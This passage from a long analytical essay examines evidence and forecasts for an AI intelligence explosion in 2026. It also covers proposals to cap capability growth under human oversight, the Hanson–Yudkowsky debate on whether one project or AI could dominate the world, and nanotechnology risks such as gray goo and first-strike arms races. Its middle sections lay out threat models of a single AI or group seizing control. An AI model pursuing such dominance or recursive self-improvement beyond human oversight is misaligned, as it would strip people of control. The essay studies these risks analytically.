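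The last obstacle is training time. Large training runs can take three months or more, but in the 17-month calculation the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. Most of the later improvement would therefore have to come without a new full-length run, for example by repeatedly refining the same model. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go, and their calculation leaves it out.

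Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimates of returns could be too high or too low. Computing power grew along with software in the years the data cover, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware, which would make the estimates too high. They may be too low because most of them ignore improvements made after pretraining. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible, but that AI's contribution to research has not yet reached the level needed to start one.

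### OpenAI's figures on its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long a person would probably need. The figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) show large gains in seven months.

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | October 2026 |
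|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These are OpenAI's own estimates from everyday use, where researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The rates could have risen partly because people learned which tasks suit the agents, or they could understate the improvement because people began to hand over harder ones. The tasks are also short. Agents that finish a third of day-long tasks may still be unable to run a three-month project, where an early mistake can spoil all the later work.

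The figures also don't show how much faster research has become. Suppose agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. Research would then be about 1.9 times as fast (1/0.54). That is well short of an explosion, and the assumption is generous because people must also explain tasks and check results. When OpenAI published an earlier set of figures in September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. It also reported that people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

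The agents can also be expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up bills of $23,000 a day. That comes to nearly $6 million per researcher over 250 working days. A company may well think this worthwhile, but the expense limits how many people can work this way until prices fall.

Chan and colleagues cite a similar trend at Anthropic, which reported that AI did 1% of research and development work with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. The two companies measure different things, so comparing 26% with 46% does not show which is ahead.

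In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that planners who expect a long wait for human-level AI should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks of one length, among those that researchers gave to agents, so it could pass 50% while AI still did a much smaller share of the research.

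Outside evaluators can check AI capabilities, but this is getting harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models for METR and found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Companies also use some models internally before releasing them, so an evaluator who tests only released models sees these improvements late.

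### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The other main piece of evidence is the sudden improvement in how well OpenAI's models predict text. OpenAI had measured loss on a fixed set of text from its own code for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain plotted these losses against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell 7.1 times as fast after that date as before it. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

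This shows a change in pace at one company on one kind of text. The second line covers less than a year, so a few models determine its slope. The cause is also unclear, because a feedback loop would produce such a break, but so would the backlog of pretraining improvements that gw suggests. In support, gw points out that the two models involved were about five or six months apart, long enough for one of the largest training runs.

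Broader measures of capability don't show a matching break. METR offered a hypothesis to explain this on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures only how well a model predicts the next token, but models solve hard problems by writing many tokens of reasoning, and some gain more from this than others. A model could therefore predict much better without solving proportionally harder problems.

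In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance explains the recent acceleration in capability scores. OpenAI's progress on a combined capability index became about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused the second speed-up on top of the first, one might expect the leading models to be improving about four times as fast as before either speed-up. But each company sped up only once, and Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

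A longer record would help separate these explanations. A better training method raises the pace of progress once, while a feedback loop should keep raising it, as each improved model speeds up work on the next. One break could have either cause, but a second and third at the same company, with no new method behind them, would be hard to explain without some feedback.

### How people read the evidence

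The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, takes the evidence of acceleration most seriously. In November 2026 it sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. All the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. Previously, even the author with the shortest forecast had given only a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

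The researcher Ege Erdil is less convinced. In a debate that same month, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. He and his colleagues also estimated from computer chess that the returns to research are too low for acceleration. The two positions are closer than they look from the dates, because a 20% chance within about two years is high for an event of this size, and both sides could support the same precautions.

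Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) that the takeoff had started, but that it would feel smooth to people living through it because they would get used to each advance. He called AI's contribution to its own development a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. He expected systems that could find new insights to arrive in 2026, which AI's results in mathematics have borne out, and thought robots that could do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. "Gentle" describes how the change feels rather than its speed. Altman also raised the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year or even a month, which might well count as fast by Christiano's test.

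Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the effects of AI to take decades. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products from them and getting people to adopt the products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work and because mistakes in fields such as medicine can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which did little to raise factory productivity for decades, until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around it.

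Their argument is a strong reason to doubt a sudden jump in world output, but a weaker objection to a software-driven explosion, because AI companies are the quickest to adopt their own tools and don't need hospitals or factories to reorganise first. Capability could therefore rise very quickly inside a few companies while the economy changed slowly. Whether that would be dangerous depends on how much an AI could do with intelligence alone.

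*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that greater intelligence could do less than people fear, because new physical technology requires experiments. In Luuk's simulation, agents choose which hypotheses to test, and a more intelligent agent more often picks a productive one. A given test takes the same time whichever agent runs it. An agent that chose perfectly finished in about 9 units of time when tests were quick, as in software, but needed 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. Being nine times as good at choosing made an agent at most nine times as fast.

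That ceiling follows from how the simulation defines intelligence. A clever researcher can also invent a cheaper test or learn more from a single result, which Luuk's agents cannot do. The simulation is more persuasive about the difference between physical and digital work. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields, which include AI research. In the quick setting, mandatory authorisation delays cut the superior agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because the agent lost so little time elsewhere.

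*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 30 November 2025) argues that there is no evidence of an intelligence explosion. It says that nobody has observed sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's article, that people made every major advance in AI design, and that loss has fallen along a smooth curve with no turning point. It adds that yearly research spending grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while annual gains on a standard test of knowledge fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

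The claim about the smooth curve has held up poorly, since OpenAI's losses turned sharply within three months. It was already weak because El Louadi calculated the losses from the growth of computing power with a scaling law instead of measuring them, so the line would have been smooth whatever the models did. The falling gains on the knowledge test are also unsurprising when scores approach 100%. The central claim has held up better. AI now does a substantial part of AI research, but people still direct it and pay for ever more hardware, and nobody has shown a loop that keeps accelerating without them.

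### Proposals to slow the takeoff

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. According to Kaplan, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a broader version to the industry. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, revise them over time, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

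Loss has two advantages as a measure: developers already track it, and it predicts well how strong a model will be after pretraining. One reaction collected in Don't Worry About the Vase was that a limit based on loss would work better than a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from getting more out of the same computers.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing its models' losses and offering to work on shared measures. He agreed that the aim should be to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he thought a limit on loss alone would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own, and that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways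 of training. Lorica would rather track the share of work on new models that AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

If companies spend a year below a limit but keep buying chips and improving their methods, the next model could be a much larger jump than it would have been without the pause. This is close to Barrett and Baum's hard takeoff from abundant hardware. They also cite the argument that an AI built earlier would probably take off more slowly because it would run on slower hardware. Companies can avoid most of this danger by raising the limit in steps that are small compared with what they could already build.

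Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures of this kind, including limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. They also want some automated research to run on isolated networks. They warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

Vinge also wanted a soft takeoff, but in 2005 he advised taking a slower route, intelligence amplification. The 2026 proposals accept AI as the route and try to control its speed. Altman and Brockman's version keeps part of Vinge's idea, because it limits the gap between AI and people, and improving people would also narrow that gap. The 2026 proposals all depend on warning signs that companies can measure, whereas the hard takeoff Vinge feared would have no obvious precursors. The evidence so far favours the newer proposals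 on this point, since both the losses and the task figures moved well before any AI could do research alone.

Vinge was much less hopeful about agreements to hold back. In 1993 he argued that every advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage that a ban would only ensure somebody else got there first. The proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic face the same difficulty, because a company that stops at a limit falls behind any company that does not. Chan and colleagues therefore ask governments to develop tools for verifying agreements. Inspectors can find a large data centre fairly easily, but they could miss a better training method, which may be only a few pages of code.

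## One dominant power or many competing ones

A company that pauses its AI research risks more if a rival can use the time to get permanently ahead. Whether a rival could do so depends on more than the speed of progress. In his 2010 survey, Sandberg described takeoffs as local or global as well as fast or slow. In a local takeoff, a single entity or small group gains the new capabilities, while in a global one the whole economy develops together.

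| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | One AI goes from unnoticed to unstoppable in a few weeks | A secret project improves its AI for two years and stays ahead of everyone |
| **Global** | Machine workers everywhere make the world economy double every month | People and their networks grow into Stock's Metaman over several decades |

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought either of the local cases could happen, and Hanson expected something like the fast global one.

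Where a takeoff starts does not determine who rules afterwards. A group that could dominate the world might decide not to, and many equal powers might agree to form a world government.

### How one power might take control

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected that the first state with assemblers could multiply its military strength very quickly. He doubted that anyone could stop the race to develop them, so he wanted a trustworthy "leading force", preferably democracies working together, to develop them first and build defences.

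In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described how a single person might gain dominant power. If uploading worked before anyone had built a human-level AI, an upload could run on faster hardware, add computing power or streamline its own mind. If each improvement made it better at finding the next, it could become superhuman while everyone else stayed roughly the same. It could then invent new technologies and, if it wished, prevent anyone else from uploading. Bostrom also described a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. Both scenarios depend on a sudden rise. If the improvements took years, other people could upload themselves and use the same techniques.

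Bostrom's "What is a Singleton?" (2006) defines a singleton as a single decision-maker at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a tyrant or a machine. Yudkowsky's examples included a galactic operating system that 80% of the population could reprogram by vote.

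Bostrom even counted a shared moral code as a singleton, provided that it came with effective means of enforcement. Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the 2008 debate, mentioned this in the comments on Yudkowsky's post *Singletons Rule OK* (2008). Another commenter objected that under so broad a definition, we already live in a singleton. However, the present world doesn't meet Bostrom's conditions, because most governments condemn wars of conquest but this doesn't reliably prevent them.

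Yudkowsky thought a good future probably required a singleton, or at least some rules that held everywhere. Without either, powers able to attack one another would waste enormous resources on defence, and nobody could stop a sadist from torturing simulated minds on a private computer. The same commenter replied that a hundred neighbours could threaten the sadist with destruction. Yudkowsky asked how they would know what was happening inside the computer, and Shulman pointed out that neighbours who spent resources on such policing might fall behind those who didn't. The commenter answered that a healthy society could check roughly how people used their resources. This would work only if everyone submitted to inspection, which is close to a rule that holds everywhere.

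Other readers feared the singleton more than the disorder. One expected that a tyrant would eventually seize any absolute power, however democratic its constitution. Yudkowsky answered that power corrupts people because of how humans evolved, and that an AI need not have the same weakness. He admitted that trusting the people who set it up was a harder problem. Shulman added that a singleton can dissolve itself, whereas nobody can recall self-copying colonists once they have left for the stars. However, a tyrant who controlled a singleton would have little reason to dissolve it.

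### Hanson's economy of uploads

Hanson worked out the main scenario with many powers. In "If Uploads Come First" (1994), he asked what would happen to an ordinary competitive economy if people could copy workers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Once a skilled worker's mind runs on a computer, making another such worker costs only the hardware and the electricity.
2. The copy can do the job as well as the original.
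3. Somebody will make another copy whenever its pay would exceed its running costs.
4. As more workers compete for similar jobs, pay falls.
5. Nobody can enforce a worldwide limit on copying.
6. Copying therefore continues until a typical copy earns about what it costs to run, which is subsistence for an upload.

For example, suppose a million programmers each earn $100,000 a year, an upload costs $5,000 a year to run, and pay halves whenever the number of programmers quadruples.

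| Programmers, including copies | Yearly pay | Yearly gain from one more copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| 4 million | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| 100 million | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 400 million | $5,000 | Nothing |

Copying stops at 400 million programmers. Total pay has risen from $100 billion to $2 trillion, but each worker earns a twentieth of what programmers used to earn. If better hardware then cuts the running cost to $2,500, copying starts again and continues until there are 1.6 billion programmers.

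Even if most people refused to be copied, the result would be the same, because copies of a single willing programmer could fill every job. Economic growth might not prevent it either. Wages have risen far above subsistence in much of the world because output grew faster than the population. But if people can copy a worker in minutes, the number of workers can keep up with almost any growth in demand.

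Copies living at subsistence would not necessarily be miserable. In the posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson expected people to authorise copies only if they thought the copies' lives would be worth living. Biological humans could no longer live on their wages, but those who owned land or other property might still be comfortable, because Hanson thought even a tiny share of such a rich economy would be plenty.

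That assumes the uploads would respect human property. Hanson argued that they would not want to rob or kill humans, because doing so would undermine the property rights they depended on to keep the peace among themselves. Yudkowsky objected that AIs with no built-in concern for people could easily agree to exclude slow, defenceless humans who contributed nothing. Hanson replied that AIs would need to preserve the same institutions and could not easily do so while exterminating humans. Yudkowsky's objection has some historical support, since European settlers in North America took land from its inhabitants while maintaining strict property rights among themselves.

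Shulman argued that humans would keep their wealth only if uploads were obedient and controllable, but that anyone who could control a large population of uploads that well could also use it to take over the world. The upload economy therefore works only if control over uploads is strong enough to protect human owners but too weak for any owner to build a loyal army.

Hanson accepted that the economy might also begin with one dominant group. If scanning and brain modelling worked while computers were still expensive, uploads would replace human workers gradually as hardware became cheaper. If modelling came last, one group might suddenly be able to make workers for far less than a human wage. In the example above, each of its first copies would earn a profit of $95,000 a year, and no other group could make copies.

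### The 2008 debate

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one project could outrun the rest of the world. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson also expected very fast growth, but across the whole economy. He thought uploads would probably come before directly programmed AI, while Yudkowsky thought the reverse.

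Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single programmed AI would suddenly and without warning go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson described the scenario as about sixty doublings of capability in a week, or one every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky replied that he imagined some years of development before the critical point, and that his argument would still hold if the rise after it took two years. Hanson said that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project might keep its secret that long.

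Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to that kind of dominance. Hanson concluded that a few great insights are not enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community.

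Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop had been too weak. A word processor speeds up typing but not thinking. If typing takes up only a tenth as much of the work as Engelbart believed, a hoped-for gain of 20% shrinks to 2%. A team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making the team 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. To advance faster than the rest of the world, a project would have to do most of the relevant research itself and automate the thinking as well. This argument explains Engelbart's failure well, but its requirements would be hard to meet for an AI project that buys its chips from other companies.

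Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the first living thing and the first human minds, each of which had effects that no one could have predicted from earlier trends. Hanson preferred to compare it to farming and industry, which also made growth much faster but spread to many groups. He attributed the difference to information. People who fell behind in farming or industry could copy the leaders, whereas our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form.

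Rival AI companies understand one another's methods, so they are more like neighbouring farmers than like chimpanzees and humans. The comparison with chimpanzees and humans would fit better if one company's AI made discoveries that its rivals could not understand or reproduce. It is therefore more useful for understanding what happens after a large gap has opened than how the gap would open.

The two writers had less trouble agreeing on what would affect the size of the gap. Hanson listed factors such as differences in resources, whether earlier wins make later ones easier, how far quality depends on a few crucial choices, and how much information leaks. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added the speed at which a competitor can turn its output into better research. He then described three kinds of technology:

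- With a smooth technology, nobody pulls far ahead even if competitors share nothing.
- With a steeper one, the leader will dominate unless competitors share their advances.
- With a technology that has cliffs, one discovery can give somebody the option of taking over the world, even if everyone has shared until then.

He thought nanotechnology was probably steep and that AI had cliffs. Hanson worried that such talk could cause the conflict it described, since anyone who expects rivals to fight for total victory has a reason to do the same. Yudkowsky answered that this belief can be self-fulfilling only with a steep technology, where the result depends on whether people share.

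Hanson eventually decided that the real disagreement was over whether an AI's intelligence comes mostly from its architecture (its basic design) or its content (the many smaller things it has learned or been given). If progress comes mostly from content, and developers follow common standards and share what they have, the whole industry may grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. A single project would need a long series of powerful insights about architecture to pull away. Hanson calculated that even twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would improve it only about a millionfold, which he considered far too little.

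Yudkowsky believed that intelligence was mostly architecture, and that a good design could learn what it needed on its own from fairly little data. He also doubted that AIs could trade knowledge, because two systems with different designs would store even the idea of an apple in incompatible forms.

Language models have confirmed parts of both views. Hanson was right that an AI would need to inherit large amounts of human knowledge, and that developers would converge on similar designs. But he called the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture "pure fantasy". Human writing is far richer than raw camera data, but training a general-purpose network on it is much closer to what Hanson dismissed than to Cyc, the hand-built database of common-sense facts that he admired. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc and about general learning, but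 wrong to expect that a little data would be enough. Developers can also get around incompatible designs by training one model on another's written answers, however each model stores its knowledge.

Hanson continued to believe that intelligence consists of many small things. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he compared it to living organisms and industry, which improve through many small changes. He said he would like to see more research on single innovations that had made a big difference. Such cases would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

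### How far apart the developers are

The record to December 2026 looks more like Hanson's picture. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. According to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points on this index, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days after Fable's release, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that OpenAI's next model roughly tied it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point lead was only about four months of progress.

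Models that anyone can download are not far behind either. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

These measures can hide important differences. When Epoch graded recent models by hand on tasks from its own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. In October, Epoch put downloadable models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Public scores also leave out the companies' unreleased models.

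Near-parity among today's AI leaders is strong evidence against one version of the local scenario. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of a typical case, in which a small team with one AI starts with resources that are tiny on a global scale. Today's leaders are large, famous companies that need some of the biggest computing clusters in the world, and a small team would have to pass them before it could take over.

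The evidence is weaker against the claim that AI abilities can jump suddenly at certain points. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead once its AI could strongly improve itself, and no AI can yet do this without human researchers. Several companies could be almost level until one of them reached that point.

### How a small lead could become a large one

Ord argues that self-improvement would widen the gap in capability between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the leader ends up dominant. The gap can widen even if the rival never falls more months behind.

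Suppose two companies are three months apart, and AI makes research ten times as fast once it reaches a certain level. In the three months before its rival reaches that level, the leader makes progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too, but the gap between them has grown from three months of progress at the old pace to 30. At 14 points a year, that is 35 points on Epoch's index, seven times the margin by which Fable 5.2 broke the record.

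Yudkowsky gave a more extreme example in 2008, although he did not expect events to go that way. One team gets working uploads a day before anyone else, in a world that already has extremely fast computers. At 10,000 times human speed, the uploads do about a year of work in the first hour. They use that work to reach 100,000 times human speed, then do more than ten years of work in the next hour. The team's advantage depends on having plenty of fast hardware ready when the breakthrough happens. If computers could run uploads at only a hundredth of human speed, a day's lead would give the team almost no advantage.

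How much of its lead a company keeps depends on how well its rival can copy it. In the example with two companies, if the rival could obtain each of the leader's advances after one month, the gap would shrink from 30 months of progress to ten. Rivals can learn from published papers, employees who change jobs, stolen files and the outputs of released models. A leader could prevent some of this by keeping its best models private, but it would lose sales. It also buys chips from suppliers that serve its competitors, so it can't keep every hardware improvement to itself.

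Even a large technical lead might not bring control of the world. Yudkowsky pointed out that a country with crude self-copying nanomachines would still face rivals with nuclear missiles. A company or state whose AI is two years ahead would have the same problem, unless the AI could disable those missiles. Rivals who saw the lead growing might also act before it became too large.

Near-parity between companies may also matter less than it seems, because governments can take them over. Shulman doubted in 2008 that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave an advanced AI project in private hands. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, so their rivalry would do little to prevent a single dominant power if the United States nationalised them. The relevant gap would then be between countries, and Raschka estimates that China's public models are about three months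 behind.

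## Nanotechnology scenarios

A short lead could also become decisive in the scenarios for molecular nanotechnology. Self-replicating machines would create both this advantage and most of the dangers.

### How an assembler would work

Drexler's assembler of 1986 was an imaginary factory smaller than a living cell. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle 2004), a survey of designs, quotes his description at length. The assembler works like a punched-tape machine tool, with its instructions encoded as a pattern of bumps on a long molecule. As a reading device moves along the molecule, the bumps trigger movements of an arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring in other molecules, and the arm places each one where it will bond to the unfinished product. With a different instruction molecule, the same machine would build something else.

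Drexler assumed that an assembler's arm could place a million atoms per second. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so one assembler would take more than a trillion years to make an object of that weight. People would need an enormous number of assemblers, and the obvious way to get them was to have assemblers build more assemblers.

He assumed a complete self-copying machine would contain a billion atoms and could therefore copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Working alone, the first machine would make 36 copies in ten hours, but if every copy also made copies, the number of machines would double every 1,000 seconds.

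| Time | Doublings | Machines | Total weight, if they are mostly carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 1 | 2 | Far too little to weigh |
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | About a milligram |
| 18 hours | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | About 1.5 tonnes |
| 30 hours | 108 | 3 × 10³² | More than all life on Earth |

Drexler imagined the first self-copying machine floating in a bottle of chemicals, so the copying would stop when the chemicals ran out. The danger comes from machines that can find supplies outside the bottle.

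### Gray goo

Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything might spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. He called for preparation because people could not risk certain kinds of accidents with such machines. The idea soon reached fiction, and University of Toronto Magazine traces it to Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, in which swarms of tiny flying robots infect people.

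Freitas, who worked at Zyvex, a Texas company founded to develop assemblers, made the first detailed estimate of how fast self-replicating nanomachines could consume the biosphere. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) considers a very simple replicator that copies itself in 100 seconds. Carbon, the main ingredient of such machines, makes up about 23% of living matter, so the final swarm could weigh about 23% as much as the biosphere. If nothing slowed replication, a single replicator could produce a swarm of that size in a little over two hours.

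But a swarm that starts in one place also has to travel, and a wind of 10 metres per second would take about a month to spread it across the globe. Releasing replicators at a million evenly spaced sites could cut the travel time to 40 minutes. A laboratory accident therefore could not cause the two-hour catastrophe, which would require a carefully planned attack.

Waste heat sets a stricter limit on how fast replicators could multiply. Freitas estimated that making each kilogram of them would release about 100 megajoules of heat. A swarm that grew slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, which he thought was near the threshold for immediate detection, would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere. A faster swarm would be hotter and easier to notice. If the last doubling took 12 days, the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water.

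These times depend heavily on the energy figure. Drexler thought that molecular manufacturing might in theory release a thousandth as much heat, which would cut the 20 months to about 15 hours. Freitas answered that nobody had a design nearly that efficient, and that machines able to digest every kind of living thing would probably waste a lot of energy. Early detection would help only people who could stop the swarm, and the defences he had in mind required nanotechnology about as advanced as the replicators.

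Freitas considered an accident highly unlikely, because a machine that could survive outdoors and consume almost anything would take a long, deliberate effort to design. By 2004 Drexler agreed. That June he and Chris Phoenix, of the nonprofit Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published the paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which the Foresight Institute announced in *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). According to the news report *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler now said that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. A desktop "nanofactory" could do the work with vast numbers of tiny tools fixed in place, each of which could do no more on its own than a part removed from a printer.

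This change rules out the accident but still allows exponential growth. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Nanotechnology Tomorrows* (2007) predicted that a nanofactory could build a duplicate in less than a day. At one doubling a day, an owner could have about a thousand factories in ten days, although none could survive in the wild.

A machine's ability to copy itself is also a poor measure of its danger. The Foresight Institute's *Self replicating machines and risk* compares a home fabricator that can copy itself, but only from cartridges of ready-made molecular blocks, with one that cannot copy itself but works from simple chemicals such as acetylene. A government that wanted to acquire the whole technology would learn far more from the second.

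### Deliberate release and active shields

Someone could still build a gray goo replicator on purpose. In 2002, Bostrom listed ways humanity might go extinct, putting deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and accidents well below it.

Drexler proposed an active shield as a defence, a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Nanomachines placed throughout the environment would recognise dangerous replicators and destroy them. The shield would have to be in place before an attack, because replicators that double every 1,000 seconds would multiply nearly 1,800-fold in three hours.

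Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought the shield would be extremely dangerous. Immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect, and Joy saw no way to guarantee that the shield would not attack the biosphere. A worldwide shield also poses a political problem, because it would put one group's armed machines in every country, which other governments might find as alarming as the replicators. The shield would work best if a singleton already existed.

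### An arms race that rewards striking first

Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, expected the greatest danger to come from ordinary rivalry between states. In a 1997 conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he worried about how quickly self-copying factories could produce conventional arms. He considered a self-copying germ that kills people with certain genes a poor weapon, because it would endanger its makers and would not stop an enemy whose machines did the fighting.

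If two countries each build 100 tanks a month and one starts a month late, the leader has 200 tanks when the other has 100, but after a year the ratio is only 12 to 11. If the factories copy themselves every 15 minutes, a country that starts 15 minutes late has half as many factories as its rival, and one that starts an hour late has a sixteenth. This proportional gap begins to close only when the leader runs short of materials or energy, which Gubrud thought might happen within hours.

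Even if neither country wanted a war, the leader would have a strong reason to attack at once, because its advantage would be large but brief. The weaker country could foresee this, so it would have a reason to begin its own build-up early and in secret.

Gubrud thought the danger would continue even if both sides were equally strong. Their machines would mix throughout the oceans and space around the Earth, often at very close range. A side that ordered all its machines to fire at the same moment could destroy many of the enemy's before any warning reached them. Nuclear weapons might deter an attack for some time, but deep shelters and swarms of interceptors would make them less frightening. Threatened countries might respond by building millions of warheads.

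Drexler had hoped that a trustworthy "leading force" would develop assemblers first. Gubrud doubted that anyone would get far enough ahead, because it costs much more to develop a technology a few years early and rivals would be hurrying to catch up. He wanted arms control with highly intrusive inspections.

The argument is weaker for early nanotechnology, which Gubrud expected to be slower and to need special facilities and raw materials. If factories took a month to double in number, an hour's delay would hardly matter. Gubrud also applied the argument to any military production fully automated by "artificial general intelligence", a term he seems to have been the first to use in print. Robots that built more robot factories would create the same incentives without nanotechnology, though over months or years.

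### Relinquishment or guidelines

In April 2000 Joy proposed in *Wired* that people give up the most dangerous technologies by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He called this relinquishment and applied it to robotics and genetic engineering as well as nanotechnology. Joy had once found Drexler's book calming, then decided nanotechnology might not work. In 1999 a physicist told him molecular electronics had become practical, and he came to think the breakthrough to assemblers would quite likely come within twenty years.

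Joy's main precedent for giving up nanotechnology was biological weapons, which the United States renounced without waiting for other countries and a treaty banned in 1972. He recognised that nanotechnology would be harder to renounce because companies, rather than military laboratories, were developing it. Inspectors would need access to commercial secrets, and scientists would have to refuse dangerous work and report colleagues who did it.

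According to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, a group that included Drexler, Merkle and Christine Peterson met in Monterey, California, in February 1999 to draft rules for developing molecular nanotechnology. Jacobstein's *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development* explains that the rules were meant to support active development while minimising the risks. The June 2000 draft said that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A designer could meet this rule by making them depend on a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature.

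Such rules prevent accidents among people who follow them, but they do not stop an attacker. Relinquishment has the same weakness, and Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit had written a story about it nine years before Joy's article. Their 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*, part of which the Foresight Institute keeps online, contains four scenarios for the arrival of assemblers:

- Everyone welcomes the technology without reservation, and a careless military research group builds a replicator that eats everything.
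- Frightened democracies ban it after scientists have already published how to build primitive assemblers. Governments and extremists continue in secret, and one of them causes a disaster.
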